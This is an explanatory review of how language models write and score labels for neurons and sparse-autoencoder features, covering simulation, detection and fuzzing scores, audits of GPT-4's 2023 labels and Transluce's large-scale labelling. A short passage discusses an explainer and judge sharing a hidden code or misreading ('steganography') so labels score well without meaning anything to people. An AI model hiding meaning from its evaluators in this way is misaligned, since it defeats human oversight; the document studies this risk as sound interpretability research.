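# Feature labels optimised against a judge model: when a high score means a label people can understand, and when it does not

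## What a feature label is and how a judge model scores it

A feature label is a short text describing what some internal quantity of a neural network responds to. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as typical examples. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, attach these labels so that people can make some sense of a model's inner state. A large language model has far too many of these quantities for people to examine individually, so other language models now write most of the labels. Language models also score them. The usual score measures how well a model that has read the label can predict when the quantity is active.

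Researchers first used the score to check existing labels. They have since used it to choose between candidate labels, guide the search for better ones, and train the models that write them. Once the score decides which labels are kept, it matters whether a high score means that a person could use the label or only that the scoring model could.

### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the result to the next layer. A neuron is one position in such a list, and it fires on a token when the number in that position is positive. In the simplest case, one could find out what a neuron does by collecting the tokens it fires on and looking for what they have in common.

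That simple case is uncommon, because a single neuron often fires on several unrelated kinds of text, which researchers call polysemanticity. Feldhus and Kopf attribute this to models representing more concepts than they have neurons, by spreading each concept over a combination of neurons. A short label for such a neuron can't cover everything the neuron fires on.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a common tool for undoing the mixture. It is a small network that researchers train to take in the activations at one layer and rebuild them from a few ingredients out of a very large stock. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained at OpenAI, an encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector $z$, keeping only the $k$ largest entries and setting the rest to zero. A decoder then adds the pieces back together:

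$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the vector $b$ to make the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ small. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction the feature adds to the rebuilt activations when it is active. Because only a few entries can be active at once, each tends to specialise, and many respond to something a person can name.

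The word "feature" also covers neurons and directions that researchers find by other methods. Each has a single value on each piece of input, which is all that labelling and scoring require.

Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, trained on GPT-4 activations, has 16 million features. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 130 years of full-time work. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had already faced this problem on a smaller scale in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, where they used GPT-4 to write and score a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. OpenAI explained in its summary of the work that manual inspection does not scale to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

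### How a model writes a label

The explainer is whatever writes the label, usually a language model. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built an open pipeline that later projects have adapted. They ran ten million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each SAE feature was active. For each feature, they then showed the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens between delimiters and their activation strengths listed after each passage. For a feature active in phrases such as "will return to" and "were forced to retreat", the explainer produced a label about prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often indicating a return or reversal.

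The choice of passages changes the label. Given the passages where one feature was strongest, the explainer wrote a label about the concept of a buffer, something that separates or shields one thing from another. Given passages from across the feature's whole range, it wrote a looser label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. A second model then used each label to pick out active passages, with an accuracy of 0.93 for the looser label and 0.74 for the other. For a feature tied to food and leftovers, the strongest passages gave the better label, which was clear and reached 0.89. The wider sample gave a confused label about prepositions, articles and possession that reached 0.54, barely above guessing.

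### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The judge is a model that makes predictions about a feature from its label and some text, without seeing the feature's real values. Researchers then compare the predictions with those values. Most published scores come from three methods of doing this.

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation. The judge reads the label and a passage and predicts an activation for every token, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between predictions and real activations over all tokens of all the test passages. With $a_i$ for the real activation on token $i$, $p_i$ for the predicted one, and bars for averages:

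$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(p_i - \bar{p})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real values, and 0 means that there is no linear relation between them. Chen (2026) notes in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that multiplying all the predictions by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves $r$ unchanged. The judge's predictions therefore don't need to be in the feature's units. They only need to show where the feature is high and where it is low.

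Most features fire rarely, so a modest random sample of text would contain few active tokens, if any. One remedy is to test on "top-and-random" passages, some where the feature fires most strongly and some chosen at random. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe this method in *Automated Interpretability*, in their notes on the OpenAI work.

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the judge has to make a prediction for every token. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI proposed two methods that take less, and Paulo and colleagues then developed them. In one, called detection, the judge sees five passages at a time in shuffled order and answers yes or no for each passage as a whole, depending on whether it contains what the label describes. For each feature, EleutherAI sampled 50 passages that activate it, five from each tenth of its activation range, and 20 random passages that do not.

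The judge's instructions include a few worked examples, which affect both the format of its answers and what it counts as a good fit. One example in Paulo and colleagues' prompt uses the label "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The sample answer accepts a passage about a tight end and rejects one about a defensive end, but it also accepts a passage that mentions only a tackle and a guard. The judge's standard therefore depends partly on the label and partly on whoever wrote the instructions, who in this case applied "specifically" rather loosely.

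In fuzzing, delimiters mark some tokens in each passage, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. EleutherAI built the incorrect items, like the correct ones, from active passages, but moved the marks to tokens on which the feature was inactive. Other pipelines take the incorrect items from inactive passages, and Chen found that the placement of the marks can reveal the answer. A label that captures the right words but not the right contexts can do well on fuzzing and poorly on detection.

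Researchers usually summarise the yes-or-no answers as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of active items that the judge accepts and the share of inactive items that it rejects:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Pr[\text{yes} \mid \text{active}] + \Pr[\text{no} \mid \text{inactive}]\big)$$

The averaging corrects for unequal numbers of active and inactive passages. On EleutherAI's 50 active and 20 inactive passages, a judge that always answered yes would be right 71% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, which is chance.

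Detection and fuzzing are appealing largely because they are cheaper than simulation. With 100 passages per label and Llama as judge, Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features costs $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing. Their estimate for simulation is $3,600 if the judge can predict all the tokens in one pass and $18,700 if it must go token by token. Writing the labels costs about $20 per 100,000 features, so even the cheaper scoring methods cost far more than writing the labels.

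Scores for the same label often differ between methods. Across 800 labels, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation but only 0.44 between detection and simulation. One label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The judge could match a marked "is needed" to the label, but many sentences contain a verb like that, and the label didn't distinguish the ones that activate the feature. A label about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, where the judge had to identify which part of the address was active.

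For some features, a low score is not evidence against the label. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model write words about reputation when it is active, although the text that activates it follows no simple pattern. Their pipeline's label for it scored only 0.6 on detection. Such a feature is called output-centric, because its effect on what the model writes next describes it better than the text that activates it. Simulation, detection and fuzzing all score a label against the activating text, so a true label for an output-centric feature can score low on all three.

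### What a good label might do

A high score directly shows that the judge can predict the feature from the label. People usually want something different from a label. They may want to make the same predictions themselves, or they may want a description they would accept as fair when they see it beside some examples. A label can easily have one of these three properties without the others.

Acceptance is the weakest of them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) says a label should be a human-interpretable approximation of the function from input to activation. It examines a common check in which raters see the inputs that activate a neuron most and say whether the label fits. This check measures only recall, the share of active inputs that the label covers. In the paper's example, a neuron fires on pets, and the six test pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear,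 a monkey and a flamingo. The labels "pet" and "animal" both cover all three active pictures, so a rater who sees only those three has no reason to object to either. The labels differ in precision, the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the neuron, which is 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal".

Paulo and colleagues measured something close to whether people accept a label. Raters saw a label with a passage and chose one of four grades, from "not related" to a description of the activation. Over 81 labels, the average grade had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. These correlations are respectable, but they don't show whether raters could have used the labels they approved to predict anything.

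A few recent studies have had people do the same task as the judge. *RouterInterp* (2026) reports a test on labels for "experts", the sub-networks among which some language models divide their tokens. Two people and a model judge each gave yes-or-no answers on 150 examples, and the judge agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other. *C2R* (2026), a paper on a method of training SAEs, reports a 97.3% match between the judge GPT-5-mini and human annotators, with a correlation of 0.74. If most of the passages did not activate the feature, two raters who mostly answered no would often match by chance, so the correlation is probably the better guide.

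*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared people with the language model Gemma on two features of an image model. Most of the people, like Gemma, worked out that the features had to do with branches and with water. They found it harder to predict the activations, which Gemma did better. The comparison covers only two features, but it suggests that someone can name the right concept and still be unable to say where the feature will fire.

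Together, these tests suggest that on ordinary labels a good judge predicts about as well as a person, and sometimes better. They don't show what happens when a search selects the labels with the highest scores. If the judge and a person read some high-scoring labels differently, a thorough search will tend to find those labels.

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) describe how this could happen. When one model serves as both explainer and judge, as GPT-4 did for Bills and colleagues, the explainer "could use an uninterpretable code, or a misunderstood concept" and still earn a high score if the judge shares the code or the misunderstanding. Unlike a code, which would look odd to a reader, a shared misunderstanding might look like ordinary English and lead the reader to make confident but wrong predictions. Atkinson and Feucht discuss the same worry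 about codes as "steganography", which means hiding a message inside an innocent text, and mention that Bills and colleagues checked for it by asking people which labels they preferred.

Oikarinen and Weng conclude that the explainer and the judge should be different models, and that the judge should be "human aligned", by which they mean that it should predict activations much as a human would. Their own work is on image models, and they tried to build the second condition in. Their judge does not guess an activation directly. It estimates the probability that a concept $c$ is present in an image $x$, on the ground that people think about concepts in that way:

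$$P(c \mid x) = \sigma\big(\alpha\, E_T(c) \cdot E_I(x) + \alpha\beta\big)$$

Here $E_T$ and $E_I$ turn the text and the image into vectors, $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and the researchers fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to a large set of images with known categories. For a label that names a single concept, this probability is the predicted activation, and the score is again a correlation.

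Using two different models as explainer and judge is much easier than making one of them interpret labels as a person would, but it may not be enough. Oikarinen and Weng compared labels from an explainer called SigLIP with labels they built from the category names of annotated image collections. With another SigLIP model as judge, the SigLIP labels scored 0.38 on one network and the category names scored 0.29. They suspect that part of the gap arose because the explainer and judge treat concepts alike, though the SigLIP labels kept their advantage with a judge from a different family. They also point to category names that the judge interpreted poorly, such as "leporid", a zoological term that covers rabbits. This label is accurate and a person can look it up, but it scores badly. If the explainer and judge had both taken "leporid" to mean leopards, the label would have scored well on a leopard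 neuron, and a reader who looked it up would have thought the neuron responded to rabbits.

Later work often uses different models to write labels and to test them. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a Qwen model and a Mistral model each write labels and test the other's. *C2R* repeats its scoring with GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini and finds correlations between 0.81 and 0.94 between the two models' scores. This suggests the scores are fairly stable, but two models from one developer could easily make the same misreading, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison with human annotators.

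### A feature that fires on "stop"

The score can favour the worse label even when no code or misunderstanding is involved. Gao and colleagues recall a feature from the 2023 OpenAI project that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label covering every "stop" scored highly. EleutherAI gives a similar illustration, in which a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Simple arithmetic shows how the wrong label can score higher than the right one.

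Suppose a detection test has 50 active and 50 inactive passages, and 5 of the inactive ones contain "stop" in some other setting, such as "bus stop". With the label "the word stop", the judge accepts all 50 active passages and wrongly accepts those 5. With the exact label, the judge rejects all 50 inactive passages, but it applies the qualification too strictly and also rejects 10 of the active ones, perhaps because a few words separate "won't" from "stop".

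| Label | Active passages accepted | Inactive passages rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the word stop" | 50 of 50 | 45 of 50 | (1.00 + 0.90)/2 = 0.95 |
| "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | 40 of 50 | 50 of 50 | (0.80 + 1.00)/2 = 0.90 |

The less accurate label scores higher. If an explainer wrote both labels and kept the higher-scoring one, readers would think the feature fires on "stop" and expect it to fire on every mention of a bus stop. The "stop" label is easy to understand, and a person who looked only at the active passages would accept it without hesitation.

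More generally, let $m$ be the share of active passages that the judge misses with the exact label, and $f$ the share of inactive passages that it wrongly accepts with the broad label. The exact label scores $1 - m/2$ and the broad label scores $1 - f/2$, so the broad label scores higher whenever $f < m$. The judge's reading ability determines $m$, while the researchers determine $f$ by choosing the inactive passages.

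Inactive passages are usually drawn at random, which makes 5 in 50 a high estimate. If one passage in 500 contained the word "stop", a random set of 50 would contain none about nine times in ten. Then $f$ is 0 and the broad label scores a perfect (1.00 + 1.00)/2 = 1.00. Paulo and colleagues note that random inactive passages cannot show whether a feature fires on a token only in a particular context or everywhere, because the token is unlikely to appear in them. Fuzzing with random marks has a similar problem, because a random mark will seldom land on a "stop" where the feature does not fire.

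Oikarinen and Weng's condition on the judge solves part of the problem. A judge that read the exact label as a careful person would might miss nothing, and the exact label would then score 1.00, above the broad label's 0.95. But if no inactive passage contains "stop", both labels score 1.00, and the scores can't distinguish them even if the judge reads exactly as a person would.

Simulation has the same weakness, and EleutherAI describes it as biased toward recall. In a sample of ten 64-token passages, the feature might fire once in each of five, always at the same strength, while the other five, chosen at random, contain a single "bus stop". A judge with the broad label would predict six active tokens instead of five, and its predictions would still have a correlation of about 0.91 with the real activations. Oikarinen and colleagues tested for this kind of failure systematically, by adding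 or deleting concept labels at random and checking whether each measure's score fell. Pearson correlation passed on evenly drawn data but failed on top-and-random samples.

Gao and colleagues argue that overly broad labels become a more severe problem in larger SAEs, whose features are sparser and more specific, and they found precision extremely expensive to measure with GPT-4 as the judge. A cheaper way to catch broad labels is to test them on inactive passages that resemble the active ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses 50 active and 50 random inactive passages per feature, and adds up to 50 "harder negatives" in which a feature with a similar decoder direction fires. If all 50 of the harder passages contained "stop" in the wrong setting, the broad label would score (1.00 + 0.00)/2 = 0.50 on them, no better than chance, while the exact label could keep its 0.90.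 Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of existing labels could not distinguish a feature from very similar ones.

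## GPT-4's neuron labels of 2023 and a stricter test of them

Bills and colleagues published their GPT-4 labels and scores for neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in May 2023.

### How GPT-4 wrote and scored the labels

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and recorded how strongly every neuron fired on every token. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, with one token per line and its activation beside it. GPT-4 replied with a short description of what the neuron responded to. Atkinson and Feucht's class notes give different figures, 50,000 examples and the top 20, but Oikarinen and Weng also say that GPT-4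 was shown five excerpts.

GPT-4 then scored each label by simulation on new excerpts, between five and ten of them by Oikarinen and Weng's account.

The team also had a more demanding score, which Atkinson and Feucht call the gold standard. It replaces the neuron's activations with the judge's predictions while GPT-2 XL is running, and measures how far the model's output moves:

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x, n = s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x, n = \mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}$$

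$m(x)$ stands for the model's next-token probabilities on text $x$, $s(x)$ for the judge's predictions for neuron $n$, and $\mu$ for the neuron's average activation. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different two sets of probabilities are, averaged over the tokens. A score of 1 means that the predictions can replace the neuron's activations without changing the model's output, and 0 means that they do no better than a constant. Calculating this score routinely took too much compute, so the team mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

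### Low scores, and attempts to raise them

OpenAI wrote that the "vast majority" of the labels scored poorly, and Atkinson and Feucht give an average score of 0.147 for the neurons of layer 10. Scores were lower in deeper layers and fell steeply when OpenAI labelled larger models. Over 1,000 neurons had labels scoring 0.8 or more, although OpenAI found most of those neurons not very interesting.

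The team tried several ways of raising the scores. Scores rose slowly as the explainer got larger. They also rose when the team trained models with different activation functions, the formulas that turn a neuron's input into its output. The team also had GPT-4 think up possible counterexamples to its labels, then revise the labels based on the neuron's activations on those counterexamples. This kind of revision can raise the score by making a label more accurate, because the new evidence comes from the neuron and not from the judge.

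Another experiment optimised against the judge directly, but changed the feature instead of the label. The team started with a random direction $v$, a weighted combination of neurons whose activation on token $i$ is $v \cdot x_i$, where $x_i$ lists the neurons' values. GPT-4 wrote a label for the direction, then used the label to predict its activation $p_i$ on each token. The team kept these predictions fixed, which made the correlation between $v \cdot x_i$ and $p_i$ a smooth function of $v$, and followed its gradient to a direction that fitted the predictions better. GPT-4 then labelled the new direction, and the team repeated the process.

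In layer 10 the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, better than roughly 98.5% of the neurons labelled by the original method. It is hard to know how much of that gain comes from more meaningful directions, because the search selects directions that GPT-4 can predict. A direction that matched GPT-4's misreading of its own label would score as well as one that matched the label's ordinary meaning.

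Bills and colleagues hired contractors to write and evaluate labels, and OpenAI reported that GPT-4's labels were worse than the human ones. GPT-4 also performed worse than people as a judge. In the team's check for steganography, people preferred the labels with higher scores. That is reassuring, but GPT-4 wrote these labels from a few excerpts, and little in that process would have led it to use a private code.

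OpenAI acknowledged further limits. A neuron might respond to a concept for which people have no word. A neuron that fires on full stops might be causing later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences, and a label based on the input text can't distinguish the two. A label also describes only a correlation, so even a high-scoring one could do very poorly on unfamiliar text.

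### Whether the neuron fires on what the label covers

Within months, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited GPT-4's highest-scoring labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose labels scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of the collection.

Their observational test treats a label as a strict prediction. If $S_E$ is the set of strings that a label $E$ picks out, the neuron $a$ should fire on all of them and on nothing else:

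$$a(q) > 0 \iff q \in S_E \quad \text{for every test string } q$$

Huang and colleagues tested whether a neuron fired on everything that fitted its label by having GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted and put each into a sentence. The share of these on which the neuron fired is the label's precision. To test whether the neuron fired on nothing else, they searched a large corpus for strings on which it fired and had GPT-3.5 judge which of them fitted the label. The share that fitted is the label's recall. They checked the test sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones. For labels about spelling, which GPT-3.5 handled badly, they used a simple program to determine what fitted.

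Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. The average F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's labels carried some information. But a reader who trusted one of these top-rated labels would wrongly expect the neuron to fire on about a third of the strings the label covered, and would miss half of the strings on which it fired. Labels about the form of words had higher precision, 0.78 against 0.62 for the rest.

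The errors were often systematic. One neuron was labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", but it fired about as strongly on "drastic", "major" and "enormous". It apparently responded to the size of a change, and the label covered only one end of the scale. Huang and colleagues inspected 100 labels with recall errors and found at least six that left out antonyms in this way. A neuron labelled "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and did not fire on days that did not follow "on". Most often, though, the strings a label missed were unrelated to it but formed a coherent concept of their own, as one would expect from polysemantic neurons.

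Some labels were too vague for anyone to say exactly what they predicted. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contained the words "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. They suggest that a restricted form of English might help, but note that people would need special training to read the labels, and that a programming language might work better.

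The test is harsh for two reasons. It counts any positive activation, however faint, as firing, whereas GPT-4 wrote its labels from the strongest activations. GPT-3.5 also set the boundaries of each label, so some of the errors may come from how it interpreted the labels, although the check by hand makes that a small concern.

Across the 300 labels, F1 had a correlation of -0.1 with GPT-4's score, so a reader could not use the score to find the reliable labels among the highest-scoring ones. Every label in the sample had scored at least 0.8, and a correlation over so narrow a range is usually weak. A label scoring 0.8 may still be better than one scoring 0.2.

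### How a label can score 0.99 and be half wrong

One cause is the problem from the "stop" example, that random text seldom exposes a broad label. Huang and colleagues work out the odds for the label "year 2000 and 2001" on a neuron that fires only on "2000", which gives a precision of 0.50. GPT-4's score used only five random excerpts, alongside the five in which the neuron fired most strongly. If a share $p$ of all excerpts contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it is

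$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p$$

With $p$ at one in a thousand, the chance of catching the error is about 0.5%. If the error is missed, the label can score a perfect 1. The calculation leaves out the five strongest excerpts, where a "2001" might well appear near a "2000", so the odds of catching the error are somewhat better than this. They would still be poor for an error involving two words that rarely appear together.

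A label with low recall can score high just as easily, because correlation gives most weight to large values. Suppose each of the five strongest excerpts contains one year on which the neuron fires at 10, and each of the five random excerpts contains one unrelated word on which it fires at 1. Given the label "years", the judge predicts 10 on each of those five years and 0 everywhere else. It misses half of the ten tokens on which the neuron fires, so recall is 0.50, but the correlation over the 640 tokens is still about 0.995.

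### Whether the neuron carries the concept

A neuron can fire on a concept without the model making any use of that neuron. Huang and colleagues' intervention test looks for use. They take a task that GPT-2 XL solves perfectly and that depends on the concept, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". They run the model on a different version of the prompt, with 2000 as the year, and record the neuron's value. Then they run the 2023 prompt again but overwrite the neuron with the recorded value. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron's value made no difference. With $b$ for the original prompt, $s$ for the other one, $z$ for the value that the neuron takes on $s$, and $\tau$ for the model's answer, the requirement is:

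$$\tau\big(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big)$$

One neuron in 307,200 can't reasonably be expected to have much effect, so they also swapped groups of neurons at once. They chose common concepts, including numbers, verbs, locations and names of people, that together covered about 80,000 labels. For each concept they set two tasks, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital, with 256 pairs of prompts per task. They ranked neurons by how confidently GPT-4's labels linked them to the concept, swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on up to all of them, and counted how often the answer changed as it should.

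Choosing which neurons to edit by GPT-4's labels worked about as well as choosing them at random. The only exception was numbers, where the labels beat chance but did much worse than simply picking neurons that fired strongly on the concept's tokens in the test prompts and weakly on the other tokens. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons picked this way accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

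Part of this result is due to the neurons rather than the labels. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer, so even a perfect label for one neuron would have failed on these tasks. The simple alternative also had the advantage of seeing activations on the test prompts. Still, its success shows that the layers contained groups of neurons that mattered, and selecting neurons by their labels missed them. Simulation could not have revealed this failure, because the judge only predicts a neuron's activations and nobody changes them to see what the model does.

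### Five prompts and five raters

While Huang and colleagues questioned the score, Lee and colleagues used it to improve the labels. They thought OpenAI's list of tokens and numbers was long and hard to follow, so they wrote four shorter prompts for the explainer. "Summary" shows the plain excerpt followed by its most active tokens. "Highlight" puts brackets around those tokens in the text. "HS" does both, and "AVHS" adds the activation values. Summary prompts averaged 959 tokens, compared with 2,338 for the original.

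They compared the prompts by simulation and by human ratings. The simulations used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as judge because they could not get the token probabilities they needed from GPT-4. For the ratings, five authors saw each neuron's activations in OpenAI's online viewer along with one label from each prompt, and rated each label from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced it. The ratings cover neurons whose OpenAI label had scored above 0.35, so the table gives simulation scores for neurons chosen by the same rule.

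| Prompt | GPT-3.5 labels: simulation | GPT-3.5 labels: rating | GPT-4 labels: simulation | GPT-4 labels: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.242 | 3.49 | 0.228 | 4.37 |
| Summary | 0.293 | 4.31 | 0.225 | 4.40 |
| Highlight | 0.260 | 4.05 | 0.224 | 4.27 |
| HS | 0.283 | 4.20 | 0.217 | 4.35 |
| AVHS | 0.279 | 3.84 | 0.222 | 4.31 |

The two measures mostly agree on the choice of prompt. For GPT-3.5's labels, both rank Summary first, HS second and the original prompt last, differing only on the order of Highlight and AVHS. For GPT-4's labels, neither measure showed a statistically significant overall difference between the prompts.

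With the original prompt, the raters put GPT-4's labels almost a full point above GPT-3.5's, but the simulation score was slightly lower for GPT-4. The neurons came from separate samples, so the comparison is loose. Still, a weak judge may be unable to use a better label, and a judge closely related to GPT-3.5 may simulate neurons more accurately from labels in GPT-3.5's style. We can't tell from the table which explanation is right.

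The rating study was small, with each of the five raters scoring one neuron per layer, for a total of 240 evaluations per explainer. The average ratings on the examples page of *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* come in steps of 0.2, as they would if all five raters had scored the same neurons. If they did, the study covers only 48 neurons per explainer. The raters also invented four of the five prompts. Lee and colleagues chose them because judging labels takes close attention and expertise. Hiding the source of each label from the raters removes the most obvious bias.

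Two labels for the same neuron could both get high ratings and still disagree. For one neuron in layer 42, the raters gave 4.6 to "phrases implying successful achievement or performance" and 4.8 to "phrases that indicate an evaluation or judgement". Only the second label would lead a reader to expect the neuron to fire on a harsh review, so at least one of the labels must be misleading.

### What remains in use in 2026

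The standard way to label features still uses an explainer, a judge and a comparison with real activations, although researchers now apply it more often to SAE features than to neurons. *NeuronScope* (2026) still labels neurons and, like OpenAI, starts by having a model write a broad first label from the text where the neuron fires most. Marked-up text has largely replaced the long list of tokens and numbers. Paulo and colleagues use a format close to Lee and colleagues' AVHS.

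Researchers also still revise labels against counterexamples. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* addresses the old complaint that labels are too broad by testing them on sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. Causal tests are less common, but Paulo and colleagues include one among their scores that need less compute. It rates a label by the effect of changing the feature, and it can explain some features that the other methods miss.

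Researchers still use simulation alongside detection and fuzzing, and they still use OpenAI's data as a benchmark, which Chen re-analysed in 2026 to look for shortcuts. The small samples remain a problem. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 SAE features in each of two models several times, drawing new activating examples at random each time. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features, where 1 means all of it and values near zero mean almost none. The results for simulation were -0.02 and -0.05. When they reworded the labels but kept the same examples, the results were 0.86 and 0.93, so the judge was responding to what the labels meant, and the instability came from the choice of examples.

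The ten features with the highest simulation scores on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as chance would predict. Average scores were much more stable, which may be why Lee and colleagues' comparison of prompts over hundreds of neurons gave sensible results while Huang and colleagues found that the score was no guide to individual labels.

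## Neuron labels produced at scale: Transluce in 2024 and Goodfire in 2026

In October 2024 the research lab Transluce released labels for all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta. MLP neurons, which OpenAI had already labelled in GPT-2 XL, sit in the part of each layer that processes one token at a time. OpenAI had used its judge model mainly to report how good a label was. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used theirs to choose each label from several candidates, and then to train the model that wrote the candidates.

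### How Transluce picked its labels

Neurons in this model can take large positive or large negative values, so Choi and colleagues labelled the two directions separately. They split a large collection of chat conversations and web pages into three equal parts. They used excerpts from the first part for writing labels, from the second for choosing between them, and from the third for final tests.

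The explainer, GPT-4o-mini, was given 10 to 20 excerpts on which the neuron activated especially strongly, with the most active tokens in double braces, and wrote a label. It wrote 50 candidate labels for each neuron and direction, using different excerpts and a different worked example in the prompt each time. A judge then scored every candidate by simulation on the 20 strongest excerpts from the second part of the text and 5 random ones, and the researchers kept the label with the highest score.

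OpenAI's style of simulation would have been too slow for this because it needs a large model and a long prompt. Choi and colleagues instead fine-tuned a small model, another copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to take a label and an excerpt and give each token a whole number from 0 to 10. They trained the first version of this judge on randomly chosen candidate labels, paired with the neurons' real activations. That version then ranked the candidates for 2,000 more neurons, and they trained the second and final version on the top-ranked ones.

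Choi and colleagues also fine-tuned the explainer, GPT-4o-mini, on the best-of-50 labels for 2,000 neurons, so that it would write labels like these at the first attempt. The original explainer needed 150 candidates to match the average score that the tuned one reached with 50. For each published label, the tuned explainer wrote 25 candidates and the judge chose one. The labelling cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. Three quarters of that went on writing the candidates, because the small judge made scoring cheap.

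One neuron in the last layer shows why a pool of candidate labels is useful. The excerpts that activate it most strongly include the words "ABLE" and "NOTABUG", the Italian "stabilito" and a Russian word containing the letters "наб". Five of the explainer's attempts scored as follows.

| Candidate label | Score |
|---|---|
| specific terms related to technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |
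| specific delimited terms, mostly technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| mentions of stability, reliability, or the quality of something | 0.08 |
| tokens with specific capitalised letters, especially "A", "B" | 0.28 |
| word fragments "ab", "stab", "LAB", "CAB", "aty", "НАБ", "EB" | 0.86 |

Here the judge chose the label that a person should also want. It is only a list, and "aty" and "EB" don't fit the pattern, but a reader can see from it that the neuron responds to "ab" in more than one alphabet. The label about stability would have misled the reader.

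Choi and colleagues got lower scores when they asked the explainer to reason before answering, and when they put more worked examples in its prompt. They suspect that both changes made the candidate labels less varied. Reduced variety can't be the whole explanation, because extra examples also lowered the score when the explainer wrote only one candidate.

### Scoring higher than an expert

Choi and colleagues compared the automatic labels with human ones. Four experts wrote trial labels, and the researchers chose the expert whose labels scored consistently higher, a co-author. This expert labelled 100 random neurons using the same excerpts as the explainer, and could check the judge's score and revise. The expert wrote about three labels per neuron in 3.6 minutes. The researchers then tested each neuron's top-scoring human label and top-scoring automatic label on the third part of the text.

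| Judge | Automatic labels | Expert's labels | Automatic label ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama, 8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 neurons |
| Llama 70B, prompted only | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 neurons |

Both differences are statistically significant. A year earlier, OpenAI had found that GPT-4 still wrote worse labels than people did.

For one neuron, the automatic label was "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning", with the examples "off-policy", "learning" and "confidence rate". It scored 0.83. The expert's label had the same subject and a longer list of examples, including "efficiency", "converge" and "outcome measures", and scored 0.74. The two labels mean nearly the same thing to a person, but their examples differ, and examples help a judge decide which tokens in a passage to mark. "Confidence rate" isn't a standard term in the field. The neuron's excerpts contain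 "upper confidence bound" and "learning rate", so the explainer may have joined two highlighted words. The phrase would confuse a person who looked it up, though having both words in the label might well help the judge.

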